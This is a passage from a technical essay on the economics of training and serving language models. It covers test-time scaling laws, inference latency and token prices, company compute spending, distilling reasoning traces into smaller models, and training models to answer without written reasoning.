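Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each request once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how to train a model that will attempt each question k times. Their Train-to-Test laws choose N, D and k together to get the best result within two separate limits:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

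C_inf is the inference budget for each token of the answer, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Because the training and inference budgets are fixed separately, the method finds the best model for a given pair of budgets but doesn't determine how to divide compute between them.

Roberts and colleagues modelled the results in two ways. The first adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

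L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) on a task. Substituting k = C_inf/(2N) turns the last term into a penalty that grows with model size, because a larger model gets fewer attempts. The best model is therefore smaller than under the Chinchilla rule.

The second method predicts pass@k directly and must account for differences in question difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the questions 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting that into the formula for pass@k gives 65% after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, because more attempts don't help with the questions it never solves. Roberts and colleagues therefore estimate a distribution of success rates for each model.

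They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The eight tasks included predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), answering science questions and doing simple arithmetic. They calculated success rates from the probability each model gave to the correct answer. Both versions gave an optimal training length of far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Of the 106 models, 85 already existed, and all of these had less training per parameter than was optimal under the laws. Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21 to test the forecast. Based only on the existing models, the first version's predictions for the new ones had an average error of 2.8% and the second's had 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. At the largest training budget, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style one on all eight tasks. The table gives some of the pass@k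 scores, with model sizes in millions of parameters.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37) | 27.3% (455) |
| Simple arithmetic | 57.9% (37) | 18.4% (901) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37) | 0.22% (611) |
| SciQ after fine-tuning | 66.8% (84) | 57.6% (347) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149) | 0.07% (611) |
| ARC-Easy after fine-tuning | 8.2% (37) | 3.4% (455) |

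The 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts at each question, while the 455-million-parameter model was trained on about 20 and had two attempts. Before fine-tuning, both kinds of model almost always failed on ARC-Easy and SciQ, so the wins there mean little.

Roberts and colleagues also compared the models after fine-tuning, a short round of further training on example questions and answers. They tried two forms of fine-tuning on three tasks, and the overtrained models still performed better each time. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat, which they connect with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which has a much larger role in current reasoning models.

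All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest training budget was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times more. At that scale the laws are a hypothesis, especially since the Chinchilla formula they build on becomes less accurate at extreme ratios.

The laws also rely on pass@k, so they apply only to users with a good verifier, such as a programmer with reliable tests. If a user has to accept the first answer, k = 1 and the first version of the law reduces to the Chinchilla formula. Sardana and colleagues' argument for a smaller model still applies to that user, but repeated sampling doesn't strengthen it. A developer should therefore find out how well users can check answers before treating repeated sampling as a reason to choose a smaller model.

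## Allowing for latency, token prices and falling costs

Counting operations shows how much work a model does, but two methods that use the same number of operations can differ widely in how much users pay and how long they wait. Prices also fall so fast that a sensible balance between training and inference can be out of date within a year.

### Memory, batches and waiting time

To generate a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes much longer than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on a single processor as

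max(pN/B, 2Nb/C).

N is the number of parameters, p is the bytes per parameter, and B is the bytes the memory delivers per second. C is the operations the processor performs per second, and b is the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The larger term determines the total time because the processor can do both at once.

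An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second and performs up to 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user's token takes 0.016 milliseconds. Each reading of the weights serves every user in a batch, so the processor can serve about 300 users as fast as it serves one. If it rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $2.69 with one user and about one cent with 300. In a larger batch, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

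Large models need several processors, which share the reading but must exchange results several times in each layer. Each exchange adds a delay, so adding processors beyond a certain number slows the answers down. Erdil finds that for short texts these delays matter more than memory speed, and that doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by only about 20% or less. Larger batches also increase the data to exchange, so a provider that wants to offer high speed has to run smaller batches, at a higher cost per token. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B reaches a top speed of 189 tokens a second, while a cheaper setup with 136 requests in a batch generates 107 tokens a second at $0.27 per million.

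As a rule of thumb, generation speed falls with the square root of model size. In the comparison by Snell and colleagues, the small model would generate tokens about 3.7 times as fast as the model 14 times larger. But at the heaviest use they considered, the small model writes 16 tokens for every token from the larger one. If those tokens form a single trace, the user waits more than four times as long, though the two models perform nearly the same number of operations.

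Providers can shorten the wait with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting each token leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. If the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens and the drafts are five tokens long, each of its passes yields 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil estimates that this can halve the time per token at the same cost.

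Each new token costs more to generate when the text is long, because the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all earlier tokens and rereads it each time. Users in a batch can share one read of the weights, but each has a separate cache, so larger batches don't reduce this cost per user. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so with 100,000 tokens of text it reads 36 gigabytes to write one more. At $2 per processor-hour, the time for these reads alone costs $6.06 per million tokens generated. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of that size.

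### One long trace or many short ones

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides enough detail to compare long and short traces on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4.00 per million output tokens and generated about 35 tokens a second for each user. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the cache takes up about 33 kilobytes per token. The table shows three ways of generating 100,000 tokens after a prompt of 1,000 tokens, assuming that 870 requests share each reading of the weights and that the speed stays the same.

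| Attempts | Waiting time | Price of output | Data read from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100,000 tokens | 48 minutes | $0.40 | 224 terabytes |
| 10 of 10,000 tokens | 4.8 minutes | $0.40 | 77 terabytes |
| 100 of 1,000 tokens | 29 seconds | $0.40 | 62 terabytes |

The user pays the same in each case, but the provider reads 3.6 times as much data for the long trace as for the hundred short ones. If users ran the model themselves, their own hardware would have to do that extra reading.

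If a person has to wait, their time can cost far more than the tokens. When an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, a 48-minute wait costs $48, which is 120 times the 40-cent price of the long trace. If the same trace runs overnight, it costs only the 40 cents. Short attempts are therefore attractive for urgent work that a program can check, while long traces suit background work.

### How providers offer the choice

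Providers offer several controls over this trade. An effort setting adjusts how much the model thinks before answering, and a thinking budget caps how many tokens it may use. Some services choose between a fast model and a slower one automatically, and some charge extra for faster responses.

Higher effort settings raise both the price of an answer and the wait for it. According to Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens in May 2026, 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6, and ran at 30 to 35 tokens a second. If a higher setting lengthens GPT-5.5's trace from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, the price of the answer rises from $0.15 to $1.50 and the wait from about 2.6 minutes to 26. Input tokens are usually cheaper because the model can process a whole prompt in parallel. Erdil estimates that they should cost about a third as much as output tokens when texts are short.

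*Cost-of-Pass* proposes comparing models by the expected cost of a correct solution. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose an attempt takes 20,000 tokens, which cost $0.08 with Kimi K2.6 and $0.60 with GPT-5.5. If Kimi succeeds 20% of the time and GPT-5.5 80%, a correct solution costs $0.40 from Kimi and $0.75 from GPT-5.5. But Kimi needs five attempts on average, and the comparison leaves out the cost of checking them.

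Another option is to try the cheap model once and pass only its failures to the expensive one. If the cheap model solves half the problems, the average cost in this example falls from $0.60 to $0.38. If checking is reliable and inexpensive, this saves money whenever the cheap model's success rate exceeds the ratio of its price to the expensive model's, which is 13% here. However, users wait longer for answers to the problems the cheap model fails.

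Customers pay more for faster tokens. Erdil's model fitted provider data from 2024 best when he assumed that a token's value to customers rises with about the cube of the speed. Doubling the speed would then make each token worth about eight times as much. Erdil inferred this from what providers chose to offer, and it probably doesn't apply to work that can run unattended.

### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

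In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million. The cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

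Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is much higher, at 73-fold a year, a median for one broad index of benchmarks. Because these declines compound, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $2,000 in two years if costs fell fivefold a year, $500 if they fell tenfold, and about $9 if they fell 73-fold.

Much of the disagreement about how fast prices fall comes from the choice of performance milestone. Epoch AI reports that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the milestone. The starting point probably matters too. The first model to reach a score may do so at a very expensive setting, as o3 did on ARC-AGI, which makes the drop to the next model's price look especially steep.

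Some estimates measure the price per token, and others measure the price of a finished task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But the number of tokens needed for a task also changes. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much as o4-mini's, but the total cost still fell because GPT-5.2 needed far fewer tokens.

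Benchmark results may also overstate the fall in costs. Better hardware and serving methods make every token cheaper, but some of the savings come from distillation, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Epoch AI also suspects that models below some minimum size can't have strong general abilities, in which case the fall may slow. The lower estimates are therefore a safer basis for planning difficult real work.

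The price of last year's capability can fall without the best results getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) note in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. A user who always wants the best available answer may therefore pay more over time, even as costs fall for everyone else.

### What falling costs do to the case for more training

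Extra training costs money now and saves inference later, so falling inference costs make it less worthwhile. If the number of queries stays constant and the cost of each falls by a factor of f per year, total inference spending over a life of L years is

(1 − f^(−L)) / ln f

times the current annual spending. The table converts this into months of spending at today's rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | Used for 4 months | Used for 1 year | Used indefinitely |
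|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 12.0 | no limit |
| 5 times | 3.1 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 73 times | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Suppose more training would halve the inference compute a model needs, and the model will be used for a year. If inference costs stay constant, the developer could spend up to six months' worth of current inference spending on the extra training and still break even. If costs fall tenfold a year, the limit is a little over two months' worth.

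Models are often replaced sooner than that. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, count about four months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. They estimate that OpenAI earned around $2 billion in that time after paying for inference, compared with about $5 billion spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Over such a short period, falling costs matter less than the model being replaced.

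Growing use counteracts falling costs. If the number of queries triples each year while the cost of each falls tenfold, total spending falls only 3.3-fold a year, and the one-year figure rises from 4.7 to 7.0 months. If queries also grow tenfold, they cancel out the fall in cost. Epoch AI's compute crunch analysis finds that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been growing about tenfold a year. Some of those tokens come from small models, so demand for any one level of capability may be growing at a different rate.

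According to the same analysis, the capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports faster growth for AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity measured by operations alone. Newer chips can therefore improve inference by more than the gain in their arithmetic speed, so an exchange rate measured in operations may understate how affordable inference has become.

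Processors produce far fewer tokens a second when prompts are long. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Nvidia's newest processors could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that agents working with long texts now dominate the traffic.

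If demand continues to outgrow supply, Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive, while smaller models take over everyday work. There are signs of a shortage. Anthropic has reduced usage limits at peak hours, and its compute costs for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term commitments at well above the price of long-term contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A shortage strengthens the case for training a small model longer, because each answer then uses less of the scarce capacity. But the training run may need the same processors, so the developer also has to count the answers it can't serve during training.

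### What companies actually spend

At the exchange rates measured for Hex and language models, Erdil's earlier rule puts inference at between about a third and 60% of total compute. Companies' spending provides a rough check on this range. Epoch AI based its figures for OpenAI on press reports, and the figures for the other companies come from a later Epoch AI analysis. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock market.

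| Company and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, and they assume that inference took 40% of its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the split as roughly even. It also reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, and $8.8 billion is 53% of that. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic are therefore within the predicted range, while OpenAI in 2024 and the two smaller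 companies spent relatively more on research and training.

Growth explains some of the imbalance, because a company trains this year's models partly for next year's users. If we compare OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 with its inference compute in 2025, the inference share is 64% instead of 26%. Z.ai had few customers, so its low inference share may reflect training for users it hoped to gain.

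Figures for 2026 show how fast compute spending is growing, but not how companies divide it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of the year, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

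The comparison with the rule also depends on what counts as training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, over slightly different periods from those in the table. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If only the final runs count, OpenAI spent about $480 million on training in 2024, and inference made up 79% of its combined spending on training and inference.

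Neither way of counting fits the rule exactly. Experiments can make the current model cheaper to run, so leaving them all out understates what the company paid for that efficiency. But many experiments fail or benefit only later models, so including them all overstates it. Spending also isn't proportional to operations. Experiments often leave processors idle between runs, and generating tokens uses only a fraction of their arithmetic capacity, so an equal split in dollars could still mean a large difference in operations.

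## Training smaller models on a larger model's reasoning traces

A company with many users can cut the cost of each answer by using a large reasoning model (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student). In this form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's whole reasoning traces as well as its final answers.

Distilling traces moves only part of the inference-time work into training, because the student still writes out its reasoning for every problem. Removing the trace takes a different kind of training. But each token usually takes less compute, because the student is smaller. The student also avoids most of the compute needed to learn to reason, since it learns methods the teacher found through reinforcement learning without repeating that search. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that students can also reproduce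 long, unnecessary reasoning, which adds compute to every query.

### The procedure

1. Choose problems, preferably ones with answers that a program can check. The choice is between many problems with a few traces each and fewer problems with many traces each.
2. Have the teacher write the traces. The developer decides which teacher to use, how long the traces may be and whether the teacher sees the correct answer first.
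3. Filter the traces. Developers usually discard those that end in a wrong answer, and may also remove repetitive or unreadable ones.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining traces, making each of the teacher's tokens more likely given the text before it. Alternatively, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades them, a method known as on-policy distillation.
5. Evaluate the student on unseen problems, including some from other subjects.

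Showing the teacher model the answer can hurt the student's performance. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), students did better when the teacher saw the answer only after getting a problem wrong than when it saw the answer every time.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large experiment of this kind. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, without any reinforcement learning, on about 600,000 reasoning traces with correct answers and 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing. The training examples averaged 5,355 tokens. The table compares five of these models with R1 and with GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

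| Model | Operations per token, relative to R1 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 4% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B student | 19% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 14B student | 38% | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B student | 86% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B student | 189% | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 | 100% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
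| GPT-4o | – | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

R1 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the larger students save little or no arithmetic. The 70-billion-parameter student needs nearly twice as many operations per token as R1. The larger students' main advantage is that their weights take up far less memory, so they run on cheaper hardware. The 14-billion-parameter student needs over 60% less arithmetic per token than R1 and scores about 10 to 13 points lower.

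DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level through its own reinforcement learning. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, over five million attempts in total. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised its score to only 60.0%.

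However, this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning and the other late training stages for R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero took about 142,000 GPU-hours, on top of pre-training a much larger model. Distillation is therefore the better choice for a small model when a good teacher already exists. DeepSeek concludes that further progress at the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

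### How many traces a student needs

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 traces. They collected 59,000 questions and had a Google Gemini model write a trace for each. They then removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve, and chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to end.

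Training on 1,000 randomly chosen traces gave only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the 50.0% from the selected 1,000, but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning, and that the traces only activated the ability. That would explain why so few traces are enough, but it would also mean the method depends on a well-trained student.

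Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces had correct answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether correctness matters. They had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained some students only on the correct attempts and others only on the wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong attempts were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. One student's accuracy on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, even though it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. The students were apparently learning how to organise a long solution, which a trace can demonstrate even if one step is wrong.

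Yu and colleagues also found that 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four attempts each. This is consistent with the large effect of selection in *s1*, where each problem had just one trace and the whole set was far smaller. Filtering by correctness is still worthwhile when a program can do it with little compute. But wrong traces are worth keeping when correct ones are scarce. Adding five wrong traces for each of 512 correct ones raised a student's average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

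### Having the teacher grade the student's attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If 0.1% of the student's tokens are mistakes the teacher would never make, then 63% of its 1,000-token traces and more than 99% of its 5,000-token traces contain at least one such mistake.

On-policy distillation addresses this by training on text that the student writes. The teacher runs once over each finished attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's score is

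log p_teacher − log p_student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 60%, the score is +0.2. Reinforcement learning usually gives only one score for the whole attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having a coach who grades every move.

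The post cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 400,000 traces and scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% by training on more traces would take nine times as much compute if the traces already exist, and 30 times as much if the teacher has to generate them. But the two methods used different teachers, so some of on-policy distillation's advantage may come from a better-matched teacher.

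Another of the company's experiments shows that much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to finding a good strategy, and that copying the strategy takes far less. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a copy of the original model. The copy matched the trained model in fewer than ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute.

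By July 2026, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had called this the dominant form of distillation for reasoning models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained this way using more than ten specialised teacher models.

But a more tightly controlled study found little difference. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, varying the source of the training text and keeping the rest of the method fixed. With the best settings, students averaged 72% after training on their own text and 73% after training on the teacher's. The choice of loss mattered more. Penalising students for missing tokens to which the teacher gave high probability produced scores of 71–73% in every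 setting. Penalising them for tokens to which the teacher gave low probability, as Thinking Machines did, produced scores from 35% to 72%. Training on the students' own text did help with harder versions of the arithmetic task, but a developer who already has good traces should try training on those first, because it takes less compute.

A higher-scoring teacher isn't always better either. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. It didn't improve with the second, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which scored slightly higher but had learned from the same data as the smaller student. When a teacher's style of reasoning differs too much from the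 student's, it helps to use ordinary distillation on the teacher's traces before on-policy distillation.

The teacher's grades also become less reliable in long traces. When Li, Zuo and colleagues had the teacher take over after the student's first 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 points higher than when the student continued alone. When the teacher took over after 16,000 tokens, the gain was only 2 points. Training worked best with student attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, far shorter than the longest traces of current reasoning models.

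### When distillation pays for itself

The following figures are invented. A developer buys 800,000 traces of 10,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, which costs $80,000, and spends $20,000 on fine-tuning. If a query then costs $0.01 instead of $0.10, each one saves $0.09, and the developer recovers the $100,000 after about 1.1 million queries. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Outlay | Saving per query | Queries to break even |
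|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0.09 | 1.1 million |
| The filter discards half the traces, so the developer buys twice as many | $180,000 | $0.09 | 2.0 million |
| The student fails on 30% of queries, which then go to the teacher | $100,000 | $0.06 | 1.7 million |
| The student writes twice as many tokens as expected | $100,000 | $0.08 | 1.3 million |

A developer who owns the teacher pays much less for traces. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating its 800,000 examples at $10,000.

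Falling prices make it harder to break even. If use stays constant and costs fall tenfold each year, as considered earlier, all future savings add up to only 5.2 months of savings at today's rate. A service with 100,000 queries a month would save about $47,000 in total and never recover its $100,000. It would need at least 213,000 queries a month to break even.

### How distillation fails

A student model can do well on the kind of problem it trained on and poorly elsewhere. DeepSeek's smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME 2024, but about half as high on LiveCodeBench. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models generalise worse than their teachers and often fail when a problem is reversed. For example, a student may solve 5 − 2 correctly but get 3 + 2 wrong. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), students that directly imitated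 expert solutions had the highest scores on the training problems but did worse on test benchmarks. Testing students on reversed problems and new subjects can reveal this weakness before users encounter it.

Students can also copy a teacher's style without its skill. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which students learned the teacher's confident tone but not necessarily its factual accuracy. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that the tokens whose rankings changed most during distillation were mainly words such as "wait" and "but". Such words help only if the model then actually checks its work. A developer can test for this by counting how often the text after "wait" corrects a wrong answer.

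Some student models are too small to learn well from a larger model's reasoning traces. Li, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen models on either long reasoning traces or short solutions for 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student's parameters | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
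| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. The model size at which long traces start to help isn't fixed. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from long traces, but it had about a hundred times more examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that mathematical specialisation reduces small models' difficulty in learning from long traces.

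### Training each model on its predecessor's costly answers

The student doesn't have to be smaller than the teacher. A developer can spend extra compute to get better answers from a model, train a successor on those answers, and repeat with the successor. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of this loop, which he called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into parts and giving them to many copies of the current model. In the distillation step, a new model learns to produce the combined answer directly. Christiano wanted to train models on tasks too difficult for a person to judge unaided.

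AlphaZero runs a loop of this kind with tree search as the amplifier. DeepSeek also tried tree search for language models, but text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and the model meant to score partial answers was hard to train.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning and filtering instead:

1. Reinforcement learning on the base model produced R1-Zero, which reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read.
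2. DeepSeek selected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces, had them rewritten in a more readable style and fine-tuned the base model on them. Further reinforcement learning followed.
3. The resulting model wrote the 600,000 correct reasoning traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again, on these traces and the 200,000 other examples, and a last round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

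Before that last round, the model scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0% for the model that generated its training traces. Scores on most other mathematics and science tests barely changed.

Training a model on its own answers can make it worse unless something makes those answers better than its usual ones. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own unselected answers, the model became worse at following instructions. Extra thinking time, a filter, or a reference solution can provide the improvement. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a single model writes attempts as a student that hasn't seen the solution and grades them as a teacher that has.

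DeepSeek's loop depends on problems with known answers, whereas Christiano's was meant to work without them. In his version, if the person and the model's copies all miss a mistake, nothing outside the loop catches it, so the successor learns it and may pass it on to the next model.

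## Training a model to answer without writing out its reasoning

Distilled student models still write a reasoning trace for every problem, which usually makes up most of the tokens a user pays for. A developer can train a model to write a shorter trace or none at all. With a shorter trace, the model can still write down the steps it most needs. A model that writes no trace has to retrieve the answer from its weights or compute it within the few forward passes that generate the answer.

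### Removing the trace

Two methods from 2024 show how to remove written reasoning, although the models they used are now far behind current ones. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on answers it had produced by slower methods that write out reasoning. They ran one of these methods on questions without using the known answers, usually several times per question, and kept the majority answer. When the task was to judge which of two responses was better, they kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. They then discarded the reasoning and fine-tuned the model to give the remaining answers directly.

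The slow method varied by task. For the word puzzles, the model first rephrased the question. For trivia questions with a misleading hint, it rewrote the question without the hint. To judge two responses, it listed criteria and scored both responses on each. For the GSM8K math word problems, it wrote an ordinary reasoning trace.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after training | Tokens, slow method → trained model |
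|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Judging responses (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The trained model could beat the slow method because the filter removed many of that method's mistakes. Without the filter, the trained model's accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5%. Some of the gain came from practice at the task, since training on filtered direct answers, without the slow method, raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. On GSM8K, training did not help, although about 57% of the training answers were correct.

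Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the trace gradually:

1. Fine-tune the model on problems with full written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360, followed by the answer, 408.
2. Delete the first few tokens of every trace and continue training on what remains. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the data.
3. After each deletion, reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running statistics to set the size of each weight change. About 2% of the time, delete a few extra tokens so that the next stage is less of a shock.
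4. Repeat until the trace is gone and the model goes straight from question to answer.

Deleting from the end of the trace worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the late steps depend on the early ones, so the network has too few positions left to compute the late steps.

| Task | Model | Trained without a trace | Full trace | Trace removed in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
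| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 74% | 31% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 68% | 51% |

The model trained to multiply nine-digit numbers answered 11 times faster than one that wrote out its steps. It can't have memorised the products, because it trained on only 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs. The model, GPT-2 Small, has only 12 layers, so it must have learned to do much of the multiplication in parallel. On word problems, GPT-2 Small kept 61% of the benefit of written steps after they were removed, while Mistral kept 43% and Phi-3 only 7%.

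These results are far better than the earlier experiment's failure on GSM8K. Deng and colleagues used about 378,000 training problems instead of 7,461, and they trained their models with the written steps before removing them. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

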